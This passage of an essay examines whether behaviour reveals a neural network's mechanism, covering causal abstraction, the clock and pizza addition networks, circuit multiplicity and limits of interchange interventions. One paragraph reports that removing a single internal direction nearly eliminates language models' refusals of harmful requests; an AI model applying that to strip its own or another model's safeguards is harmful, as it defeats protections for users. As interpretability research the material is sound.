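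Davies sets three conditions for tacit knowledge. The first, semantic description, requires the system's inputs and outputs to mean something, as sentences do. The second and most important, causal systematicity, requires inputs with a relevant similarity in meaning to pass through a shared mechanism. If a network completes many different sentences about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris", for example, one internal part or process must help produce all those answers. The third, syntactic structure, requires the inputs to share a physical property that sends them to the shared mechanism. In Evans's language, that property is the written mark "a".

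Davies thought networks would fail on syntactic structure. They represent a word by a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern changes with the context, so "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from "coffee" in "a cup of coffee". No single pattern is common to every use of the word, so nothing guarantees that every use reaches the same mechanism.

Budding replies that the condition is too strict. Language models turn words into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She argues that this similarity can serve in place of a shared property. The suggestion is plausible, but similarity comes in degrees, so someone has to decide how similar inputs must be to belong together, a decision that an identical mark would make unnecessary. A network could also give two questions similar embeddings and still process them through different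 mechanisms, so the case for tacit knowledge depends mostly on the evidence for causal systematicity.

Her evidence comes from a 2022 experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues changed a few of a language model's internal weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in a different city. The model then usually gave the new location when the question was rephrased, and its answers about unrelated things mostly stayed the same. This is roughly what we would expect if the model's answers about the tower's location shared a mechanism. If the model had memorised each sentence separately, the change should have affected only one of them.

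Budding rightly calls the evidence preliminary. The edits did not always carry over to rephrasings and sometimes altered unrelated answers. The experiment used GPT-J, an early language model. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that editing other places in the network worked about as well as editing the place where the fact seemed to be stored.

Hase's result points to a general difficulty, which also arises for a mechanical adding machine. If someone painted a 6 over the 5 on its units display, all 1,000 sums that should end in 5 would come out wrong. The change is systematic and acts through a part that those sums share, but it has nothing to do with the rule for adding. An intervention with general effects therefore shows only that the answers have a common cause. Showing that this cause is the rule also requires an argument about what the shared part does.

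### What it takes to carry out a computation

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a more exact account of what Wright called embodying a program. Its example is a circuit with four inputs and one output, which we can picture as four switches and a lamp. One part of the circuit checks whether switches 1 and 2 are in the same position, and another does the same for switches 3 and 4. The lamp comes on if the two checks have the same result.

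The lamp therefore comes on whenever an even number of switches are on, so a circuit that compared 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 would produce the same output for all 16 settings. Like the two grammars for "Kim eats apples", the two circuits group the parts differently but give the same results. If we jam the part that makes the first comparison, switches 1 and 2 stop affecting the lamp in one circuit, while switches 1 and 3 stop affecting it in the other. The remaining two switches still work in each case. This is the same kind of evidence as Evans's evidence from loss, except that the experimenter causes the damage.

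Causal abstraction turns this kind of test into a definition. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be a detailed model of the physical system and $\mathcal{H}$ the simpler computation that it may be carrying out. A map $\tau$ translates states of the system into states of the computation, and a map $\omega$ pairs each permitted change $i$ to the system with a change to the computation. The condition is

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

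for every permitted $i$. In words, if we change the system, let it run and translate the result, we must get what we would have got by making the matching change to the computation and running that.

One part of a computation can be spread across several parts of the system. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network in which one unit is active when input 1 is larger than input 2, and another when it is smaller. Both are inactive only when the inputs are equal, so the two units together detect a match, though neither does alone. In a trained network, the relevant states may involve many units, and a researcher may have to combine the units' values in new ways to see the computation.

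It is difficult to decide how much freedom she should have in this translation. With no limit on it, almost any large enough network that solves a task counts as carrying out every algorithm for that task. The picture theory of mental imagery and Anderson's translated rival would also count as the same computation, since every state and every change in one has a counterpart in the other. Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept the permissive definition, but they deny that every true statement of this kind explains something.

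For them, a good explanation also predicts what the system will do in new cases. Suppose a child can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces have the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or both differ. If she does this by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results, she should also succeed with pairs of arrows, provided she can tell up from down. If she fails, we should conclude that she had a more limited rule for shapes and faces. The permissive definition cannot settle which rule she has if we apply it only to the cases she has already solved.

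The account also needs to say when an internal part represents something. Geiger and colleagues consider another circuit for the four switches, in which one part computes the answer directly from all four and passes it to the lamp. A second part checks whether switches 1 and 2 match, but nothing else in the circuit uses the result. An experimenter who only recorded the second part's state would think she had found the first step of the computation, because that state always indicates correctly whether the two switches match. If she jammed the part, she would see no effect on the lamp.

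Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes conditions that would rule out the idle part. An internal state represents a feature of the world if it carries information about that feature, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman proposes that these conditions are jointly sufficient and leaves open whether all of them are necessary. Behaviour is robust if it survives small changes in circumstances, even if it is unsuccessful. Someone who always reads a map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, but the map still helps to explain where she ends up. By this standard, a system can tacitly follow a mistaken rule as well as a correct one.

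### What an experiment has to show

An experimenter could test a system that uses Evans's language by changing the state that she thinks connects a with John so that it connects a with Harry. If she is right, the ten sentences containing a should now be about Harry, and the other 90 should mean what they did before. If only Fa changes, the system probably has a list. If all 100 change, she has damaged something more general. If the ten sentences become nonsense, she has found a part they depend on but hasn't shown what it contributes. She should also check sentences that she didn't use to find the state, since her result may hold only for her own examples.

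The experimenter doesn't always have to open the system, because she can observe learning, loss and revision from outside if she is able to watch the system change. Wright even argues that evidence of this kind would decide which theory of the brain states we accept. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) make a similar case for neural networks, recommending that researchers study unusual inputs and patterns of breakdown for signs of particular algorithms, instead of only measuring how often a model succeeds. Quine's challenge is therefore strongest against an observer who has only a list of correct sentences.

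Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has a single correct division into parts. A biologist can study a cell, an organ or a whole animal, and the most useful description depends on what she wants to explain or control. This is compatible with Evans's test, because if a speaker has 20 states for words, each state is made up of many smaller parts. But not every description is equally good. If correcting Fa leaves the other nine sentences about John unchanged, the word theory is wrong about that speaker at any level of detail.

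None of these tests concerns why anyone made the system that way. Suppose a travel company teaches its customers Evans's language from a phrase book, and they end up knowing 100 separate sentences. The company may have chosen the phrase book because the trip lasts only a weekend, or because nobody at the company knew the grammar. Either way, the customers would pass and fail the same tests. Another company might teach each word separately, hoping its customers will learn to combine them, and find that they have memorised whole sentences instead.

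## Trained networks that behave alike and compute differently

Like the travel company, researchers who train neural networks can't be sure what the networks have learned, but they can repeat the training a hundred times, change one detail, and examine the insides of the resulting networks. These experiments support the special sauce objection only to the extent that the networks behave alike, which varies a lot between studies.

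### The same test score

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and in the starting weights of the small final component that produces the answer. On new sentences of the same kind, all 100 were right between 83.6% and 84.8% of the time. On average, two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time.

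A model can do well on that test by assuming that a sentence follows whenever all its words appear in the one before. This shortcut fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer", which doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On swaps like this, the worst copy got 0% right and the best got 66.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes one group of copies that used syntax with some success and another that treated a sentence as little more than a bag of words.

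Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google made the general point in 2020 under the name "underspecification". A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently once people use them. The makers are then in much the same position as outsiders, because they can't tell from their own test which of these models they have.

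But the copies' responses to the swapped sentences are behaviour too. An outsider who thought to test those sentences could have sorted the copies without looking inside them, so these results mostly show how much behaviour an average score leaves out.

Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, compared scores more strictly and also examined the networks' internals. The study trained pairs of small networks to read handwritten digits, and each pair started from identical weights. One network learned the digits 0–4 and then 5–9, while its partner learned 5–9 and then 0–4. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same order and the same settings. Mutlu counted a pair as matched once both networks reached 97% accuracy and their scores differed by at most 0.2 percentage points. Of the 20 pairs, 16 matched within 10,000 training updates.

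To compare the insides, Mutlu used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two networks arrange the same images in the same way, so that images close together in one are close together in the other. It is 1 for identical arrangements, up to rotation and scale. The history score is

$$H = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CKA}_1 + \mathrm{CKA}_2}{2}$$

where the two values come from two of the network's deeper layers. The matched pairs had an average score of 0.139, with a range from 0.103 to 0.212. They also disagreed about 3.06% of the images.

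More training didn't remove the difference. Five pairs trained for 50,000 updates had an average score of 0.153 at 10,000 updates and 0.190 at the end, but Mutlu doesn't claim that the score really grew, because there were so few pairs. The effect also appeared in five pairs whose networks saw all ten digits throughout but saw upright and sideways images in opposite orders. All five pairs matched, with an average score of 0.162 and 3.17% disagreement.

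The difference doesn't seem to mean that one network lost useful information. Mutlu froze the networks and trained a simple new classifier on the last hidden layer of each. With 50 labelled examples per digit, the classifiers did 0.58 percentage points better on the networks that started with the digits 0–4, but with 500 examples per digit the advantage shrank to 0.09 points.

The 3% disagreement is close to the most that networks this accurate can have. When two networks give different answers, at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate can't exceed the sum of their error rates. At 10,000 updates, the networks in the 20 pairs had average error rates of 1.40% and 1.52%, which allows at most 2.91% disagreement, and the measured rate was 2.74%. Assuming that both figures come from the same test images, the two networks in a pair were both wrong on at most about 17 images in 10,000, so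 their mistakes were almost entirely different even though their scores were nearly the same. The BERT copies were each wrong about 16% of the time and could have disagreed on up to 32% of examples, but they disagreed on only 6.9%. They shared far more of their mistakes than the digit networks did, although they agreed less often.

So Mutlu's pairs don't compute one function with two mechanisms. An outsider who showed both networks 110 random test images would have about a 95% chance of finding one on which they disagreed. And networks with different outputs must differ somewhere inside, so some of the history score may just be this behavioural difference seen from within. One of Mutlu's other experiments fits this reading. When the networks used LeakyReLU units, which pass on a little of a negative signal instead of none, the score after 50,000 updates fell from 0.155 to 0.115, and disagreement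 fell with it, from 2.56% to 1.44%. (This is weak evidence, since there were only five pairs.)

The study also lacks a necessary comparison with pairs that learned the digits in the same order but saw the individual images in a different shuffle. If such pairs also scored around 0.14, task order would not explain the score.

### The same answer to every sum

Some tasks are small enough to test on every possible input. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add numbers as people do with hours, where 8 + 6 = 2 because the count starts again after 12. Their clock had 59 hours, which gives 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible sums. They examined two networks that got the sums right and concluded that the two used different methods.

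Both networks place the numbers on a circle. On a 12-hour clock, each number is 30° further round than the last, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°.

The clock method adds the angles. This gives 420°, which is a full turn and another 60°, so the answer is 2. The network stores the coordinates of each point, not its angle, so it has to multiply them:

$$\cos(240^\circ + 180^\circ) = \cos 240^\circ \cos 180^\circ - \sin 240^\circ \sin 180^\circ = (-0.5)(-1) - (-0.87)(0) = 0.5$$

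A similar formula gives 0.87 for the sine, and (0.5, 0.87) is the point at 60°.

The pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers instead. For 8 and 6, this is (−0.75, −0.43), which lies inside the circle in the direction of 210°. For 1 + 1, which also makes 2, the midpoint is on the opposite side, at 30°. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on this line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, and the points closest to a line form two opposite slices, like slices of pizza. The network only has to compute which pair of slices contains the midpoint. It doesn't matter which of the two slices that is, so the network can use absolute values and needn't multiply its inputs.

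A network gives every possible answer a score and picks the answer with the highest one. For the sum $a + b$ and a possible answer $c$, the two methods give

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(30^\circ(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \big|\cos\big(15^\circ(a-b)\big)\big| \times \cos\big(30^\circ(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor in the pizza score is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, and it shrinks as the two numbers move apart on the circle. These four sums all make 2:

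| Sum | Clock score for the answer 2 | Pizza score for the answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 + 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 10 and 4 are directly opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, where all the slices meet. The midpoint of 1 and 7, whose sum is 8, is also the centre, so the method can't distinguish the two sums. A clock with 59 hours has no exact opposites, but some pairs are nearly opposite. The trained network compensated by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair nearly opposite on one circle was closer together on another. The pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle, 91.4% with three and 100% with all six. The clock network needed only three circles to get 100%.

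An outsider who sees only the answers can't tell these two networks apart, even after all 3,481 sums, but she can if she also sees the scores. Zhong and colleagues measured how independent the right answer's score was of the difference between the two numbers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The pizza network scored 0.17 and the clock network 0.85. Calculating this measure requires no access to a network's internals. A company that returns answers without scores therefore hides, intentionally or not, some evidence about the mechanism.

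A network's architecture is also evidence of how it computes. Attention, the part of a language model that combines information from different places in the input, can multiply. Zhong and colleagues varied its strength, and the networks mostly used the clock method when it was strong and the pizza method when it was weak. But an outsider who knew this setting shouldn't be too confident about the method, because only 34% of the networks with a single layer of attention arranged their numbers in clean circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, most of which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

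### The same picture

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared networks that each draw a single picture by computing every pixel's colour from its position. Each internal unit also has a value at every pixel, so a researcher can view those values as a picture too.

The original networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing the ones they liked, while a program mutated and recombined the networks that generated them. Kumar and colleagues took the network for one of these images, a skull, and rewrote it in a standard layered form that performs the same computation. They also used gradient descent, the usual training method, to train another network to draw the same skull.

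The two networks built the picture very differently. A bred network can produce a symmetrical image by passing the horizontal position through a function that treats left and right alike, so everything computed from the result is also symmetrical. A trained network can instead learn the left and right halves separately and happen to make them match. Kumar and colleagues call this "fractured" because it splits one idea into disconnected pieces. They call a network "entangled" if parts that should be independent affect each other. For a butterfly from the same website, *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes the trained network's internal patterns as asymmetrical and poorly aligned with the picture's main structures.

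*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that changing a single weight in a bred network tends to alter the whole picture in a meaningful way, while doing so in a trained network tends to alter it incoherently. Evans would have recognised this kind of evidence that the networks compute differently, since both produce the same picture but respond to revision in different ways.

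It is less clear that gradient descent is the cause. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated part of the analysis on a new skull image, bred by AI models instead of human users. Changing the network's weights mostly left something that still looked like a skull, but no single weight neatly opened the mouth or the eyes. The paper also notes that its skull differed from Kumar's to begin with, and that breeding can change a network's layout while ordinary training keeps it fixed. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can also find well-organised solutions, for a narrow range of depths and connection patterns. Kumar and colleagues say that the problem does not necessarily affect every network trained this way. Their suggestion that it holds back large language models is a hypothesis, and experiments on skull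 images can do little to confirm it.

This is probably the best experimental case of one behaviour with two mechanisms, but the match has limits. Kumar and colleagues say that the trained network produces precisely the same image, while *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* says only that training can "closely match" it. The comparison also covers only a grid of pixels, but these networks accept positions between the pixels and beyond the frame, so two networks could agree on the whole grid and differ when someone zoomed in. The result is therefore compatible with the proofs about recovering a ReLU network's weights from its outputs, which assume exact outputs for any input and concern a different type of unit.

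### Evidence that networks converge

Other researchers think that networks become more alike as they improve. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that as networks grow and learn more tasks, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. Small networks that read digits or draw skulls are weak counterexamples, because the hypothesis is about large networks that learn many tasks. Kumar and colleagues object to the wider optimism that this hypothesis is part of, arguing that a network can perform better without being better organised internally.

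Networks may use different mechanisms even if their representations converge. Zhong's clock and pizza networks both place their numbers on circles. A researcher who compared only this first step would have found strong agreement and missed the later step where, according to Zhong and colleagues, the methods differ. Mutlu's networks show nearly the reverse, since they arranged the digits differently but held almost the same information about them.

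The universality hypothesis is that similar networks trained on similar data will form similar circuits, which are small sets of components that carry out a particular task. The clock and pizza algorithms seemed to be a counterexample until two papers challenged that interpretation in 2025.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that Zhong's clock networks don't use the clock method. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and grouped the units that worked on the same circle. The clock method adds two angles, which gives another point on the circle, so the signals reaching these units should form a thin ring. The pizza method averages two points, which can land inside the circle, so the signals should form a filled disc. They found the disc in both networks. They then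 trained hundreds more networks and compared where the units responded most strongly. The clock and pizza designs were almost indistinguishable, although the small difference was statistically significant. They conclude that the clock method is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, claim instead that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. If a number from 0 to 11 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and also when divided by 4, it can only be 2. Each remainder narrows the answer to a group of numbers, and only one number is in both groups. Since 59 is prime, it can't be split up like this, but a circle can still roughly narrow the answer to numbers near each other on that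 circle. A few circles that order the numbers differently then leave one good candidate. McCracken and colleagues show that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of hours, and found this pattern in clock networks, pizza networks and simpler ones.

Whether the signals form a ring or a disc is a question of fact, and if Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, Zhong and colleagues misdescribed one of their networks. But more careful measurement alone can't settle whether two methods are versions of one algorithm, as McCracken and colleagues acknowledge fairly openly. They compare the question to breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a web of links by visiting all the nearest neighbours first. Programmers can write it with different ways of storing the list of places to visit. Most would call the resulting programs the same algorithm, but someone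 who had to repair one would care about the difference. Zhong's two networks must also differ internally, because one scored 0.17 and the other 0.85 on the same measurement.

### When two mechanisms count as one

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) offer a way to test whether two networks share a mechanism without first working out what it is. They call two descriptions of a mechanism equivalent if they fit exactly the same networks.

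Their test starts by finding the components of each network that play no part in the task. Altering these gives variants of the network that must still have the same mechanism. The next step is to compare the internal states of the first network with those of one of its own variants and with those of the second network. If the two networks have different mechanisms, the first should usually be closer to its own variant. If they share one, the variant should have no advantage, and either could turn out closer. Sun and Toneva run the comparison in both directions and calculate

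$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

where $n$ is the number of rounds, each with two comparisons, and $s$ is how often the network's own variant was at least as close. After 100 rounds, $s = 100$ would mean that the variants had no advantage, which gives a congruity of 1. If the variants won all 200 comparisons, the congruity would be 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose mechanisms they had written themselves. The networks had to say whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the methods sorted the list and checked the result, and two counted to look for duplicates. Sun and Toneva made 100 versions of each, all at least 96% accurate. Networks with the same method had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between two different sorting methods and 0.01 between a sorting method and a counting method. Someone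 who only wants to know whether a network sorts can treat the four sorting methods as one, but telling them apart requires a stricter threshold.

They then tested language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that two sizes of GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, used the same circuit for this task, and that models in another family, Pythia, shared a different circuit across a wide range of sizes. The test results mostly matched those findings, with average congruities of 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly close to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva can't fully explain why. The results are decent evidence that mechanisms recur within a family and that two families can do the same simple task in different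 ways.

According to the theory behind the test, there is no single right answer to whether two networks share a mechanism, because it depends on how detailed a description of the mechanism is. If the description includes every detail of a network's circuit, only that exact circuit fits it, so even two carrying machines with slightly different levers would have different mechanisms. At the other extreme, the table, the carrying machine and the counting machine all have the same mechanism, because the description treats the whole network as one step from input to output and fits anything with the same function. Sun and Toneva argue that any useful notion of equivalence has to fix a level of detail between these extremes.

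The strength of the special sauce objection depends on how much detail a description of the mechanism includes. With enough detail, behaviour almost always fails to reveal the mechanism, but few people would care about what it leaves out. The objection is false by definition if the description has too little detail. It is interesting only at a level of detail that somebody has a reason to choose, and a good reason is that it predicts something. When Zhong and colleagues left each network with one circle, the pizza network failed completely for particular differences between the two numbers, while the clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. Anyone who needs to know how a damaged network will fail has a reason to treat these as two mechanisms, even if both are versions of the same abstract algorithm.

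An outsider can't run Sun and Toneva's test, because it needs the internal states of both networks and a list of the components that don't matter. For the GPT-2 and Pythia models, Sun and Toneva took that list from researchers who had already found the circuits by intervening on the networks.

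## What looking inside a network adds

Someone who can record or change a network's internal states can answer some questions that they couldn't answer from any number of outputs. How much this helps depends on the question, and some results cast doubt on the idea that looking inside a network will reveal a single correct mechanism.

### What it costs to tell mechanisms apart

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, worked out which claims about a mechanism a finite experiment can establish, and how many trials it needs. (The paper is a preprint, which means that its authors released it before peer review.)

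Suppose two sealed boxes produce the same outputs, but each has a lamp inside. In design A the lamp comes on in 90% of trials, and in design B it comes on in 50%. Each time an experimenter sees the lamp come on, the odds in favour of A rise by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Each time it stays dark, they fall to 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 of what they were. If the box really is A, the logarithm of the odds rises on average by

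$$0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2 \approx 0.37$$

per trial. This average is the information distance from A to B. If the experimenter sees only the outputs, the distance is zero, because both designs make every output equally likely.

Most claims about a mechanism have many possible rivals. He and colleagues therefore define $D^*$ as the distance from the real mechanism to the closest one that would make the claim false, assuming that the experimenter divides her trials among the available measurements in the best way. If $D^*$ is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim. Otherwise, let $\alpha$ be the largest chance of accepting a false claim that she will tolerate. Any procedure that is sure to establish the claim in the end needs, on average, at least

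$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. With $\alpha$ = 5%, the top line is 3.00, so telling A from B takes at least 3.00/0.37, or about eight trials. If A's lamp came on in only 60% of trials, $D^*$ would be 0.020 and the minimum would be about 149.

### Two systems with the same outputs

The paper's clearest example is a pair of four-unit systems. In the recurrent system, each unit turns on if an odd number of the other three were on at the previous update, but it errs 15–22% of the time. The experimenter sets unit 1 and reads it again two updates later. The first update passes her input to the other three units, and the second passes it back. The starting states of units 2, 3 and 4 also reach unit 1, but each arrives twice and so cancels itself out. Without errors, unit 1 would therefore return to the state she gave it. With errors, it returns to that state 57.8% of the time.

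The other system is a feed-forward chain, in which signals travel in only one direction. Unit 2 copies unit 1, unit 3 copies unit 2, and each copy is right 69.7% of the time. Two updates after the experimenter sets unit 1, unit 3 matches that setting 57.8% of the time.

He and colleagues chose this pair because the two systems differ in integrated information, written φ, which measures roughly how much of a system's causal power would disappear if someone cut it into parts. φ is 0.28 bits for the recurrent system and zero for the chain. According to integrated information theory, consciousness consists in φ. Many scientists dispute the theory, but φ is a good test case because behaviour doesn't determine it.

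When an experimenter sets the input and reads the output two updates later, $D^*$ is exactly zero. If she also records unit 2 after the first update, she can expect odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, even with a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time. If she records all four units, she needs about four trials. These figures are for choosing between two known systems. To establish that φ exceeds some value, she has to rule out every mechanism whose φ is below that value, which takes far more data. In another network of this kind, the best procedure needed a median of 39,000 observed updates.

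The example is a precise version of the unfolding argument, which Doerig and colleagues published in 2019. They pointed out that every recurrent network has a feed-forward twin with the same inputs and outputs, so behaviour cannot support a theory on which only the recurrent network is conscious. A proof by He and colleagues shows that such a twin exists for any delay between input and output that the experimenter chooses. They conclude more narrowly that behaviour alone cannot tell the two networks apart, but a recording from inside can.

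Even the claim about behaviour holds only at the chosen delay. The error rates in the paper imply that after four updates the recurrent system's output still matches the input 51.2% of the time, while the chain's matches it only by chance. An outsider who tested the systems after four updates could therefore tell them apart, but would need about 10,000 trials. A different chain could match the recurrent system at that delay, much as Moore's rival machine with a counter can match a record of any given length.

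Recording is not always enough either. In one five-unit network, He and colleagues left two units unrecorded. The recordings then depended only on the product of two numbers that describe how reliable those units are, so 0.8 and 0.4 gave the same data as 0.64 and 0.5, however long the recording lasted. An experimenter could tell the two cases apart by setting one of the hidden units just once.

A claim can also be true by a wide margin and still take many trials to establish, because φ can jump from one value to another as a network's settings change gradually. Right beside one of these jumps, the claim that φ exceeds half a bit is true by 0.39 bits, but a slight change to the network would make it false. Halving the distance to the jump roughly quadruples the number of trials needed.

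### Circuits in networks that are always right

He and his colleagues then trained 30 small recurrent networks to process six binary digits and output, after each digit, whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 got every answer right.

The researchers used interchange interventions, which copy part of the internal state from one run into another, to find out which of a network's six hidden units carried the running answer (whether the number of ones so far was even or odd). For example, the network reads 110 (even) in one run and 100 (odd) in another. The experimenter copies the values of two units from the second run into the first, which then continues with 010. The first run would normally end on "odd", since 110010 contains three ones. If it instead ends on "even", the right answer for 100010, those two units carry the running answer.

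He and colleagues tried every set of units on all 512 combinations of this kind to find the smallest set that worked more than 90% of the time. That set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. An outsider who tested all 64 sequences would have got the same answers from all 30 networks.

The threshold exaggerates the variety somewhat. If the best pair of units works 89% of the time in one network and 91% in another, the two networks' circuits differ in size, although their mechanisms may be nearly the same. In one language model, the circuit grew from two attention heads (the parallel components that carry out attention) to three and shrank back to two during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed between 97.3% and 99.2%.

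The largest experiment tested claims of the form "at most this many attention heads are enough to carry the answer" on seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion weights, for tasks such as recalling a country's capital. Before the first live test, the team wrote down each claim, the sets of heads they would try and the number of interventions they expected to need. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each, and 89% of the intervention counts fell within the predicted range. Three models from one family recalled capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the middle-sized one needed exactly two heads and the other two needed exactly three.

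They also studied why models refuse harmful requests. In five models, removing a single direction (one pattern across a layer's values) cut refusals from between 65% and 91% to at most 1.4%. Certifying that refusal depended on such a direction took at most 200 live tests. Counting refusals from outside would never have shown this. (The team counted a reply as a refusal if a refusal phrase appeared near its beginning, so the result says little about how useful the other replies were.)

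These certificates have a narrow scope. Each one limits the chance of error to 5% for its own claim only, so the guarantee would allow about eleven false claims among 220. Every certified set of heads did also pass a check on new prompts. The team ran each live audit once. They exchanged heads only at the last position in the prompt, so the results don't show how the model processed the earlier words, and they apply only to prompts like the ones sampled. A certificate that three heads are enough to carry an answer doesn't show how the model worked the answer out.

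### Eighty-five circuits for one small network

People who study circuits often want to find the one circuit that performs a task and the one algorithm it carries out. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the field's usual criteria ever identify a single circuit or algorithm. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. A network can compute this in many ways, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

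The network was small enough for the researchers to check every possible circuit. They deleted parts of it and ran what was left, and 85 different circuits gave the right answer every time. They then tried to label each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent labellings per circuit. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places where each might be running. They found 159 places that passed every interchange intervention, including some for each algorithm.

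Larger networks had more circuit explanations. The median network had 38 with two units per layer and 910,000 with five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four tasks.

Many of the labellings probably come from forcing a graded signal into two values, though that doesn't account for the 85 circuits. Suppose a unit's value is 0.1 when both inputs are off, 0.5 when one is on and 0.9 when both are on. Someone who counts every value above 0.3 as "on" will call the unit an OR gate, while someone who sets the threshold at 0.7 will call it an AND gate. It would be simpler to say that the unit counts how many inputs are on, but the labels allow only two values.

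Méloux and colleagues suggest that the lack of a unique explanation may not matter if each explanation lets people predict and control the network. Similarly, two formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. The suggestion seems right for someone who wants to change an answer, because she can use any of the successful explanations to decide where to intervene. But someone who wants to remove a dangerous ability can't stop at the first circuit she finds, because another may still produce the same behaviour.

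They also concede that a toy network may be unrepresentative, and later studies of language models disagree about how serious the problem is. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues' *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for a simple copying task, some with common words and others with rare ones. The circuits contained different connections, but those found with rare words also worked for common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of their performance. The team concludes that the search method picked different samples of one mechanism. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small networks to copy from the prompt on one cue and recall a memorised answer on another, and the tests distinguished the two.

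*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports the opposite. Varying several reasonable choices in its analysis produced circuits that were not interchangeable in function. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) gives a possible reason for such disagreements. In language models from three families, alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

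### When the translation does the work

An interchange intervention can also mislead when it is used for causal abstraction, which requires the experimenter to translate between the network's internal states and the steps of an algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it if there is no limit on how complicated the translation can be.

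The two most important assumptions are that the internal state keeps all the information about the input, and that for every possible output there is some internal state that produces it. Roughly, the translation can then recover the input from the internal state, calculate what the algorithm would output after an intervention, and choose an internal state that makes the network produce that output. The translation does the calculation, and the network does little more than output the result. Anderson's rival theories of mental imagery used the same trick.

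Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. The task was to complete sentences like the one about John, Mary and the drink, and the algorithm checked the order of the names. They trained flexible translations between this algorithm and language models whose weights were still random. The match was perfect, even though these models couldn't do the task.

One remedy is to allow only linear translations, which can rotate the network's values but can't carry out a long calculation. In the same experiment, linear translations came close to a perfect match only after the model had been trained, and their success roughly followed the model's ability. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify preferring linear translations. Some networks seem to store information in non-linear ways. A linear translation also sometimes scored higher than the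 model, so the translation may have learned part of the task too.

A better remedy is to test the translation on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible translation on one set of names and tested it on another, the match largely disappeared. Their theorem guarantees that a perfect translation exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that it would work on new ones.

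Sun and Toneva accept that some ambiguity will remain even at a fixed level of detail unless the permitted translations are also restricted. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) expresses hope that coarser descriptions could remove some of the redundancy, but notes that current measures still allow several explanations.

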